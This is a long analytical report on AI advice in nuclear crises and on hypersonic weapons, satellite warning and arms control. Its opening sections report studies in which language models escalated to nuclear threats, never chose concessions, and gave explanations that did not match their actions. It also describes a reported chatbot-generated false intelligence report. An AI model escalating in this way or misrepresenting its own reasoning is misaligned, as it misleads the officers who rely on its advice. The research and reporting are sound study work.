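In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had a median peak of 175 on the scale and crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time. With a deadline, its median peak rose to 900 and it crossed the threshold every time. The deadline meant whoever was behind at the end would lose for good. The models had no less time to compute, so the result doesn't show that machines panic like people when time runs short. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario.

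Eight of the 30 options in Payne's 21 games were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne asked the models for one action per turn, not a list of options for a human leader, but if models like these drew up such a list, it might well leave out concessions.

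The games also suggest that a model's explanations would be a poor safeguard. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident mechanism then turned it into all-out war. In another, Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, yet chose a strategic nuclear threat that turn. Getto wants AI systems to give readable explanations before anyone may act on their recommendations, but he also writes that these models can't explain their own reasoning. If he is right, his rule would either exclude them or produce plausible explanations that don't reflect their reasoning.

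There are good reasons not to read much into these games. Payne cast the models as leaders of Cold War-style superpowers, one of them inclined to take risks, and every game produced a winner. A model that has learned from histories and novels about brinkmanship may simply continue the story it is given, and it suffers no consequences if a city is destroyed. The models also played only one another, so the games can't show whether people with the same instructions would have conceded more.

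### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and his colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, answered some of these objections with a much larger test in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern nuclear escalation. The rest concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how hard to press other states not to build them. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 answers.

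In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers counted how often each model chose either nuclear option rather than marking answers right or wrong, because even experts disagree. The rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Random guessing would have given 40%. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

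The models were less consistent than these averages suggest. The next table shows how often each model gave the same answer all five times in the escalation scenarios, and how often its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | Same answer five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
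| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

On roughly a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation, and whether she was shown a nuclear option would depend partly on chance. An officer who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one. Engineers can make a model give the same answer each time by reducing the randomness in how it picks words, but that would only hide the variation. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

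Which country the model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states differ in their nuclear doctrines. Adding that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Other studies they cite found that rewording a crisis prompt can change the decision, and that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

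The test also gave a small example of what a fixed menu can hide. When the researchers reran a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and not cooperating had left out. In most cases across the sample, at least one reviewer could match the new proposal to the model's usual answer, so the menu hadn't distorted the results badly. But a leader in a crisis may need to see the condition attached to an offer.

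The benchmark's makers acknowledge its limits. The model chooses once from a list, which is not how a planning staff would use it. There is no human baseline, all the prompts are in English, and two people wrote all the scenarios. The results apply only to the model versions tested.

### From advice to launch

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of whole games and the second is a share of single answers. Games lasted 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the setting of Payne's games, including the opponent's moves, the rules for winning and the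 longer list of nuclear options.

Neither figure therefore estimates the chance that a real AI system would start a nuclear war. No state is known to have given a language model launch authority, and a real system would have different instructions, data and safeguards. The simulations are better evidence of how a model might advise people. They show that its recommendation can depend on the wording of the question, the choice of model and luck, and that a model may threaten readily and almost never concede. A staff that saw such a tool handle one crisis well before buying it would still know very little about it.

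Counts of a model's choices also cannot measure its influence on the person who decides. A bad recommendation does harm only if someone accepts it, and the benchmark paper lists the study of people and models working together as future research. Such a study would need to give the same scenarios to two groups of officers, one deciding alone and the other seeing the model's advice first. The difference between the groups' decisions would measure the model's influence.

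### The Chinese ship

A machine's mistake can pass through several people, as happened in 2026. That spring, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

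The information about the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst fed a chatbot public information and secret signals intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

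The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command didn't respond to CNN, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that US Central Command didn't immediately respond to AFP. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Department of War, but the other reports trace it to CNN's sources, so that attribution shouldn't count as official confirmation. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

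If the account is right, people were in the loop throughout. The analyst could have checked the cargo against the manifest, and the officers planning the boarding could have asked where the claim came from. The second use of AI probably made these checks less likely, because a claim in the usual format looks as if someone has already checked it. An analyst could have made the same mistake without AI, and one case can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more frequent. A source told CNN that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Some officials also described pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

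People did stop the operation, which supports the case for human control. But the reports don't explain what made the officials look again, so outsiders can't tell whether a procedure worked or someone happened to be curious. The officials also had more time than a missile would allow, since a warship can wait another hour before it sends a boarding party.

### Conditions that a state could test

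A government could make human control less dependent on luck by setting conditions for it and checking in exercises that they are met. Officers would need independent data, enough time to decide, a real right to refuse, and practice with a machine that gives wrong answers.

Each officer would first see the raw data from separate sensors and record her own judgement, and only then see the machine's assessment. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment used a similar order, and the same measurement would be possible here because a log would show every time an officer changed her mind and whether she was right to. In some exercises the machine's display would stay blank, because a crew that can't reach an assessment without the machine has no independent grounds for rejecting the machine's assessment. Recording a judgement first takes some seconds, which may be the strongest practical objection.

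A rule can set a **minimum time to decide**, based on tests. Testers can give crews the same false assessments with 30 seconds, two minutes and five minutes to respond, and find the point at which they begin to approve too many. If crews need three minutes and an attack from a nearby submarine would leave them one, the machine's assessment shouldn't go forward as something a person has approved. The rule also has to settle what happens when time runs out. If an unanswered assessment goes forward automatically, the officer is only on the loop, even if the policy requires a person in the loop. If it stops, a real warning might stop with it, so the separate sensor reports should still go to the conference, marked as unassessed.

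**A practised right to refuse.** A refusal has to change what happens next, and NORAD's repeated denials in June 1980 were slow to do so. An exercise can test this by having one officer refuse and watching whether the assessment stops, goes to someone with new evidence, or goes to a superior who approves it on the same screen. Officers also need to know that refusing in good faith won't hurt their careers. Inspectors could check this by comparing the promotion records of officers who refused with those of their colleagues. Getto's proposal to document every military use of AI would help by providing the records needed to make the comparison.

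Drills in which the machine gives false assessments would measure how often officers approve them. By the 3/*p* rule, a crew would have to reject 30 false assessments in a row to show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than one in ten, and 300 in a row to show that it accepts fewer than one in 100. The drills must also include correct assessments, because otherwise a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

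The number of drills is manageable only if the machine is often wrong, which makes the test unlike real service. Officers who know that half the assessments are false will check every one, but in real service the machine might be right for years, and they would lose the habit of checking. If testers made it wrong in only one drill out of 20, the 30 false assessments would take 600 drills, or more than 11 years at one a week. Ten crews could share the drills and finish in a little over a year, but the result would then describe the average crew, not the one on duty during a crisis. With one false assessment in every 20 drills, testing the stricter limit of one in 100 would take 6,000 drills.

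A state could realistically use drills to show that its crews catch most of a machine's mistakes, but it would struggle to show that they catch 99%. It could at least find the crews and screen designs that do badly. The president is harder to test, because nobody can order him to attend 30 drills, and he may see his first false assessment during a real crisis.

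## What do hypersonic weapons change about warning of a first strike?

The estimate that a president has less than 10 minutes to decide assumes a ballistic missile, which climbs so high that distant radars can track it for most of its flight. Hypersonic weapons fly much lower, so radars detect them far later, although satellites still detect the launch. For most of the flight, nobody can be sure where the weapon will land.

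### Why speed isn't the difference

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about a mile per second. Long-range ballistic warheads have flown much faster than that since the late 1950s, but the word now usually refers to two newer kinds of weapon that can steer through the atmosphere.

A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, like a ballistic warhead. It then falls back into the upper atmosphere, pulls out of its dive and glides, using the thin air to stay up and turn, before diving on its target.

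A hypersonic cruise missile uses a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it at supersonic speed. Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, explain that a scramjet works only above about Mach 4, so a rocket has to accelerate the missile first. A scramjet burning ordinary jet fuel can't produce useful thrust above Mach 7 or 8, and many long-range gliders fly faster than that. In a 2013 test, the American X-51A flew at about Mach 5 for three and a half minutes, roughly 20 km up.

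According to the Congressional Research Service, the key difference between a glider and a ballistic warhead is the glider's ability to change course, not its speed. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) tested the claims about speed by simulating both on identical rockets. They based their glider on the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle, and used a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, which Acton (2015) estimated from HTV-2 test flights in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*. In the simulation, the glider began to glide about 10 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km/s.

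From then on, drag slows the glider. At 6 km/s it is moving at a good part of orbital speed, so its lift has to support only about 40% of its weight. As it slows it needs more lift, which brings more drag. For a level glide from speed v₀ down to v₁, a simple formula gives the distance covered:

distance = ½ × (lift ÷ drag) × r × ln[(g − v₁²/r) ÷ (g − v₀²/r)]

Here r is the distance from the Earth's centre and g is gravitational acceleration. With the HTV-2's lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, the glider would slow from 6 to 3 km/s over about 5,900 km, close to the 6,000 km in Tracy and Wright's full simulation.

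A ballistic warhead avoids this drag by flying through space, but its usual high arc makes its path longer. In the model, a glider takes about 25 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and a ballistic missile on that arc takes 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021). A ballistic missile can also fly a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, if it carries a lighter payload. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, calculate that such a missile could reach Washington in about 21 minutes from the closest Russian missile field, 7,500 km away. So an attacker who wanted to save time already had a faster option than a glider.

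Michael White, then the Pentagon's director for hypersonic research, accepted that intercontinental gliders don't reduce flight time by much, but told Breaking Defense that flight times were "not the relevant metric". He thinks gliders matter because they can evade missile defences, which is a fair point.

### How late the radar sees it

A ground radar can't see through the Earth, so an object becomes visible only when it rises above the horizon. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and h is the object's altitude, the distance along the ground at which this happens is:

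distance = R × arccos[R ÷ (R + h)]

For an object 40 km up, this gives about 710 km. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which increases the distance to about 820 km. A glider travelling at 5 km/s covers that in under three minutes. A ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,200 km is visible from about 3,600 km away, even without the correction, and at 6 km/s it takes ten minutes to arrive.

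| Object | Altitude | Speed | Distance when radar can first see it | Time to reach the radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead, usual arc | 1,200 km | 6 km/s | 3,600 km | 10 minutes |
| Ballistic warhead, depressed trajectory | 300 km | 7 km/s | 1,900 km | 4.5 minutes |
| Glide vehicle | 40 km | 5 km/s | 820 km | 2.7 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 20 km | 1.8 km/s | 580 km | 5.4 minutes |

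These are rough figures for a radar at the target with a clear view to the horizon. They are also based on fixed altitudes and speeds, although real weapons slow down and descend. After gliding 6,000 km, the model's vehicle would have slowed to 3 km/s and would arrive a little over four minutes after coming into the radar's view.

The United States places radars well forward of its cities, so it can confirm a normal ballistic attack about 20 minutes before impact, by Wright and Fetter's estimate. These radars help less against hypersonic gliders. A glider that flew directly over one would be visible for about five and a half minutes, then disappear over the other horizon while perhaps still thousands of kilometres from its target. It could also fly around the radar and never come into view.

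### What the satellites still see

Infrared satellites detect the rocket that launches a glider as easily as they detect any other large missile. They may also be able to track the glider itself, because friction with the air heats its surface to well over 1,000 °C. Scientists disagree about how brightly it would glow.

Tracy and Wright estimated that the older American warning satellites, known as DSP, can detect a source that emits at least about 20 kilowatts per steradian (the power emitted in a given direction), and that the newer SBIRS satellites can detect one that emits about 6. In their model, a glider that starts at 6 km/s stays bright enough for DSP to detect over about three quarters of its range, and for SBIRS over almost all of it.

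Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, found an inconsistency in Tracy and Wright's model. Tracy and Wright calculated the heat using a shallower angle than the glider needs to produce the lift they assumed. To produce that lift, it has to fly with its nose up by about 14 degrees, which shelters its upper surface from the oncoming air and keeps that surface cooler. Candler and Leyva's simulation reduced the glider's estimated brightness at 6 km/s from 43 to about 3 kW/sr at the wavelengths DSP uses, and from 370 to 22 kW/sr at those SBIRS uses. DSP would therefore miss the glider, but SBIRS would still detect it.

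In a response, Tracy and Wright (2023) accepted the better aerodynamic data, which hardly change the flight times. They also pointed to an earlier simulation by another group that found a radiant intensity of roughly 100 kW/sr, compared with Candler and Leyva's 18. A difference in altitude explains only part of that gap. All of them agree that the newer satellites can detect a fast glider, but they disagree about how far its signal exceeds the detection thresholds. Those thresholds are estimates because the real sensitivity of SBIRS is secret.

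The margin matters most near the end of the flight, when the glider has slowed and cooled. In the original model, SBIRS could no longer detect the glider once it slowed to 1.6 km/s. It could still go another 400 km forward or 200 km to one side, leaving an area of possible targets about the size of Pennsylvania. If Candler and Leyva are right, SBIRS would lose sight of it at a higher speed, and the area would be larger.

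White objects in Breaking Defense that detecting a glider isn't the same as tracking it accurately enough to shoot it down. A much rougher track would be enough for warning. Officers who know that rockets have left a missile field and that something hot is heading toward them have fairly good evidence of an attack, but they lack a reliable estimate of the target and confirmation from a sensor that relies on different physics.

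### The weapons in service

Two of the following weapons aren't gliders, though news reports often call all of them hypersonic. Zircon is a scramjet cruise missile. Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile whose warheads are hypersonic only in the sense that every long-range ballistic warhead is.

| System | Type | Range | Payload | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard (Russia) | Glide vehicle on an intercontinental missile | Intercontinental | Nuclear | In service since December 2019, probably in small numbers |
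| Zircon (Russia) | Cruise missile, not a glider | About 400 km | Conventional, with a nuclear option uncertain | In service on ships, and possibly first used in early 2024 |
| Oreshnik (Russia) | Ballistic missile, not a glider | Up to about 5,500 km | Several warheads, nuclear or conventional | First used against Ukraine in November 2024, without nuclear warheads |
| DF-17 (China) | Glide vehicle on a medium-range missile | 1,500–2,000 km | Usually described as conventional, with a nuclear option uncertain | Deployed |
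| DF-27 (China) | Longer-range missile reported to carry a glide vehicle | 5,000–8,000 km, by Pentagon estimates | Uncertain | Reportedly tested in 2023, extent of deployment unclear |
| Dark Eagle (United States) | Glide vehicle on a truck-launched missile | About 2,800 km | Conventional | First battery equipped |

The public evidence is weakest for the DF-27. It is better for Dark Eagle, but doesn't yet show that the weapon works well. The US Army activated its first Dark Eagle battery at a base in Washington state on 12 December 2025 (Sweitzer, *Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon System Battery activates on Joint Base Lewis-McChord*, 2025). That month the Pentagon's test office said the missile had yet to prove effective in rigorous testing (Bloomberg, *US Army Says It's On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon*, 2025). By April 2026, officers had asked to send it to the Middle East for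 possible use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, said in an interview that the battery had everything it needed for operations. El Cronista's *United States completes deployment of its new hypersonic missile* reports that a battery carries up to eight missiles and that the third battery is more than half built. Having all the equipment doesn't resolve the test office's doubts, but an adversary planning for the worst would probably assume that the missiles work.

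### Three ways into a crisis

A short-range strike on leaders or command sites leaves the least time. According to Breaking Defense, a regional hypersonic weapon takes 10 to 20 minutes to fly a mission that takes subsonic aircraft or cruise missiles two hours or more. A Zircon would cover its full 400 km range in about four minutes. Berlin is about 1,600 km from Moscow, so a Dark Eagle battery in Germany could reach Moscow. The Russian government might then have roughly 10 minutes to find its leader, brief him and get a decision. The deployment is hypothetical, and the battery's eight conventional missiles couldn't destroy Russia's nuclear forces. But they might hit airfields, antennas or radars that those forces depend on, and Russian officers couldn't know in advance that only eight were coming.

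A warning crew may also be unable to tell whether a warhead is nuclear, because satellites and radars measure only heat, speed and position. The Congressional Research Service writes that the United States, unlike Russia and China, isn't known to be developing gliders for nuclear warheads. Russia and China might therefore guess correctly that an American glider was conventional, while the United States would have more trouble judging a Chinese one.

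Russia's Oreshnik missile posed the same problem in November 2024, although it isn't a glider. Russia fired it at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with non-nuclear warheads, and the Kremlin said it had warned the United States 30 minutes beforehand. The warning helped because sensors couldn't show whether the warheads were nuclear, but a state that wants surprise won't give one. A conventional strike could also be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war if it hit a radar or communications site that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement.

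The third danger is uncertainty about which country is the target. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, so computers can predict where it will land. In Wright and Fetter's example, a glider that starts at 6.5 km/s could travel over 6,000 km forward and up to 1,400 km to either side. Pyongyang is roughly 700 km from Vladivostok and 800 km from Beijing. If the United States fired such a glider at North Korea, Russia and China might both be unsure for several minutes whether it was aimed at them.

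A glider's ability to manoeuvre can also reduce the danger that a country mistakes a strike on someone else for an attack on itself. An American intercontinental ballistic missile aimed at North Korea would probably pass over Russia, whereas a glider could avoid Russian territory. That would reassure Russia only if it could track the glider and believed the glider wouldn't turn towards it.

All three dangers could make an early strike more tempting. The Congressional Research Service warns that if both sides have weapons for prompt attacks on valuable, well-defended targets, each may think it has to strike first to succeed. A war could then begin without either side having planned one.

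### What older missiles can already do

Sceptics argue that hypersonic weapons add little to a nuclear first strike, and they are mostly right about a strike on the United States. No existing American defence could stop a full-scale Russian or Chinese ballistic missile attack, as White and Tracy, who disagree about much else, both told Breaking Defense. A submarine close to the coast can already cut warning to 15 minutes or less, which is shorter than the flight time of an intercontinental glider.

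An attacker using gliders can also deliver fewer warheads per missile. Russia puts a single Avangard on an SS-19 missile that could carry six ballistic warheads. Russia says it built Avangard so that it could still retaliate through any future American defence, and that ability may even be stabilising. Avangard could also hit critical targets quickly in a first strike, as some American analysts reply, but so could the missiles it replaces.

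A hypersonic glider would be a poor choice for killing the American leadership without warning. Wright and Fetter think such an attack would need as few as five nuclear warheads, or ten to allow for failures, aimed at places such as the White House, the Pentagon and Strategic Command. They consider putting a warhead into orbit on a rocket disguised as a satellite launcher, then bringing it down before it completes a full circuit. The United States, China and Russia launched 303 space rockets in 2025, so one more might not attract attention. The first sign of attack would be a short engine burn in orbit. From an altitude of 120 km, the warhead could then reach the ground in as little as 1.5 minutes.

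China reportedly released a glide vehicle from orbit in a 2021 test, but Wright and Fetter argue that gliding would defeat the purpose of such an attack. The vehicle would lose more than a kilometre per second of speed pulling out of its dive, and a full-length glide would add more than 20 minutes to the attack. They also stress that any disguised attack would be enormously risky, so an adversary would consider it only if it already expected an American nuclear strike.

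The sceptical argument is weaker for regional conflicts. Before gliders, most American conventional strikes at regional distances relied on subsonic aircraft and cruise missiles, which leave hours to move mobile launchers or get a leader to a bunker. A conventional weapon that arrives in 10 to 20 minutes puts part of a nuclear force under time pressure that used to come mainly from ballistic missiles. China has the most reason to worry, because many of its nuclear and conventional missiles are on land and the Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning.

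### Does later confirmation require automation?

The pressure to automate comes from the gap between satellite warning and radar confirmation. Wright and Fetter published a minute-by-minute timeline for a ballistic missile attack on the United States. The second column below applies it to a glider that flies for 25 minutes and is first detected by radar about three minutes before impact.

| Event | Ballistic missile | Glider |
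|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Warning teams report their initial confidence | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| The president joins and is briefed | Minutes 4–10 | Minutes 4–10 |
| Radar confirms the attack | Minute 10 | About minute 22 |
| Impact | Minute 30 | Minute 25 |

A forward radar might detect the glider sooner, but an attacker could plan a route that avoids the radar. Wright and Fetter write that, under current American doctrine, the president can launch land-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. In their timeline for a ballistic missile attack, the president finishes deliberating 13 minutes before impact. If the United States needed the same margin against a glider, the president would have to decide by minute 12, about ten minutes before the radar could confirm the attack.

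A government in this position might want software to do what the radar can't do in time. An AI model could track the glider by its heat and estimate its path and the probability of an attack long before minute 22. Engineers are already working on parts of this. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts the flight path of a hypersonic missile. Such a forecast could help officers narrow down the target. But in a real attack, an enemy would have programmed the turns into the missile's guidance computer, and a model trained on past flights could assign high confidence to a wrong forecast if a turn was unlike any in its training data.

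The forecast also can't replace the radar, because it uses data from the same infrared satellites that raised the alarm. If those satellites or their software are wrong about the launch, they may be wrong about the glide too. In the earlier calculation, an alarm was far more likely to be real if a second, independent sensor confirmed it. Better analysis of the satellite data might make an unconfirmed alarm more reliable, but it can't provide independent confirmation.

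Faster software would not save many minutes either. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, analysis of the satellite data takes about three minutes. Officers spend most of the next six reaching the president and his advisers and briefing them. An instant assessment would move the briefing from minute 10 to about minute 7, but radar confirmation would still come at minute 22.

The argument for automation depends on the United States wanting to launch before impact. If it is willing to ride out an attack, a late radar confirmation matters much less, as long as someone who can give orders survives. Wright and Fetter suggest that, in a crisis, the president or his successors move to aircraft or shelters that could survive an attack. They also mention planning responses in advance, which would save time but commit leaders to a choice before they know what has happened.

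Automation is more tempting for a state with few submarines, a highly centralised leadership and an enemy whose missiles could arrive in 10 minutes. If machines saved three of those minutes, the leader might have five to decide instead of two. But if the state's radars couldn't confirm the attack until the last three minutes before impact, the leader would have only an unconfirmed warning to consider during the time gained. The state would be safer if it used AI to track the hypersonic glider and required the display to mark the attack as unconfirmed until a second kind of sensor had detected it.

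## How could hypersonic forces be monitored without driving an arms race?

A state that fears hypersonic weapons wants to track each one in flight. In peacetime it also wants to know how many a rival has, where they are and when it tests them. A state can build tracking satellites on its own, but those satellites can also guide interceptors, which gives its rivals a reason to build more missiles. Counting a rival's weapons in peacetime is less threatening, but it depends on the rival's cooperation, and Russia stopped most of this cooperation with the United States in 2023.

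### Following a glider from satellite to satellite

Most American early warning satellites watch from about 36,000 km up, where a glider that has slowed and cooled may be too faint to detect. A satellite 2,000 km away would receive over 300 times as much of the glider's heat, because the signal weakens with the square of the distance. Small satellites carry smaller telescopes, which cancels part of that gain.

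The Space Development Agency, the Pentagon office building a low-orbit network, places its satellites roughly 1,000 km up, according to *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* (Smith, 2026). From there, a satellite could in principle detect a glider at an altitude of 40 km from about 4,100 km away, five times as far as a ground radar could. But the satellite moves over the ground at about 6.4 km/s. A glider flying the opposite way at 5 km/s would cross its whole field of view in 12 minutes at most, and real sensors cover only part of that area. Several satellites therefore have to track one glider in turn.

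A single infrared sensor measures the direction of a hot object but not its distance. If two satellites see the glider at once, their lines of sight cross at its position, and a series of positions gives its speed and heading. Software then predicts where the glider will be when the next satellite can see it and sends the prediction to that satellite by laser link. The satellite searches the predicted area, matches the hot object it finds there to the prediction, and continues the track. If it matches the wrong object, the track will follow that object instead of the glider.

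Gaps in coverage matter much more for interception than for warning. A glider that turned at half the acceleration of gravity during a one-minute gap would end up about 9 km from its predicted position. An officer who wants to know which country is under attack can ignore that error, but an interceptor would miss.

In late 2026 the United States had little of this network in orbit. The first operational batch, Tranche 1, is due to have 126 data-relay satellites and 28 missile-tracking satellites. An October launch brought the number in orbit to 84, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*, but all of these are relay satellites. The Space Development Agency had previously launched only 28 demonstration satellites.

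The laser links were also late. In March the agency's director said it had not started connecting the Tranche 1 satellites to each other and was about three months behind (Defense Daily, *Next SDA Tranche 1 Launches Likely In May Or June, Director Says*). By September he hoped to have the whole batch in orbit within six to eight months (Defense Daily, *Second Tranche 1 Data Layer Satellite Launch Weeks Away*). Another 54 tracking satellites are due in Tranche 2, and in July the agency ordered 36 more for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*).

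The new satellites still can't replace radar as a second kind of sensor, but they would view a glider from several angles, which protects against errors like the 1983 false alarm caused by sunlit clouds.

### Golden Dome and the fear of a first strike

The tracking satellites are part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump announced in 2025. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines burn, while it coasts through space or while it glides. No such interceptor exists yet, but the Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion for prototypes. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists first flights planned for 2027, a final test in 2029 and purchases from 2030.

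Critics quoted in *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* say that stopping even 10 missiles could take tens of thousands of satellites. Cost estimates run from $175 billion to $3.6 trillion. Golden Dome may also be politically fragile because of its price, partisan disputes and its close association with the president (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

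Even a weak missile defence can alarm a rival that expects to face it after suffering a first strike. *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) describes a long-standing Russian fear that the United States would attack Russia's nuclear forces first and use missile defences to stop whatever survived. Suppose Russia has 1,550 warheads and an American defence can stop 100. If Russia fired everything, 1,450 would get through. If an American strike had first destroyed 90% of the warheads, Russia would have 155 left and only 55 would get through. A strike that successful is very unlikely, not least because of Russia's submarines, but a cautious Russian planner would still have to consider it.

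This fear has already influenced what Russia builds. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it said the treaty could last only if the United States did not improve its missile defences. The United States replied that its defences were meant for limited attacks and would not affect the balance with Russia. Russia developed Avangard, its intercontinental glider, after the United States left an earlier treaty that limited missile defences. American interceptors designed to hit gliders would give Russia and China a reason to build more gliders or other weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could fuel a new arms race.

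The United States could tell rivals that most of its tracking satellites are for warning. According to *Sierra Space finishes first plane of SDA missile tracking satellite structures* (Oxford, 2026), only some of the Tranche 2 tracking satellites will carry sensors accurate enough to help guide interceptors. The United States could easily publish how many, but a rival couldn't inspect the sensors in orbit and would probably assume that every satellite had the more accurate kind.

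Vaddi and Acton suggest a different kind of reassurance. The United States would demonstrate that its interceptors in Europe are too slow to catch Russian intercontinental missiles. That wouldn't work for orbiting interceptors, which pass over Russia and China many times a day. A legal cap on interceptors would address the fear more directly, but the United States has made clear that it won't accept binding limits on missile defence.

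### Sharing the warning without the track

States could share the data needed to calm a crisis without sharing the data needed to guide interceptors. A warning centre could tell its counterpart when a rocket was launched, from which region, and roughly where it was heading. It would hold back the second-by-second positions that an interceptor needs, and it could round the location and delay the message slightly to hide how good its sensors are.

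In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where US and Russian officers would work side by side and share data on missile launches. It never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability.

Such a centre would be least useful when one side appeared to be attacking the other, which is the case that matters most. If Russian sensors indicated an American attack, Russian officers would have little reason to believe an American colleague who said nothing had been launched. The centre would work better for launches by third countries and for research rockets like the one that alarmed Russia in 1995, because neither side would gain by lying about them. It might also help if the United States fired a conventional glider at North Korea and wanted Russia and China to know where it was heading. They would have to trust the message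 at first, but they could check it against their own data as the glider flew.

Chatham House proposes a more modest step, in which the United States and China would tell each other which new weapons worry them and why. That would reveal no sensor data. It might show American planners which parts of Golden Dome China fears most, although China would have an incentive to exaggerate.

### How New START counted Avangard

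Counting a rival's gliders is easier than tracking one, provided the rival cooperates. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It didn't mention hypersonic gliders, but *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START* (Vaddi, 2019) explains how Russia's Avangard system fitted the treaty's definitions. Its rocket was an intercontinental missile of a type the treaty already covered, and its glider counted as one warhead because it survives re-entry into the atmosphere and delivers a weapon to a target. Russia accepted that the treaty applied to Avangard.

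American officials then had several ways to keep count of Russia's missiles. Russia had to declare where each missile was and notify the United States when it moved one. Each missile had a unique identifier, so inspectors could follow it from production to destruction. Russia also had to exhibit new weapons, and in November 2019 it showed Avangard to a visiting American team, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

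Under New START, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At up to ten of them, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. These inspections gave good evidence of how many warheads a missile carried, but not necessarily of what was under the covers, so the exhibition of Avangard was useful as well.

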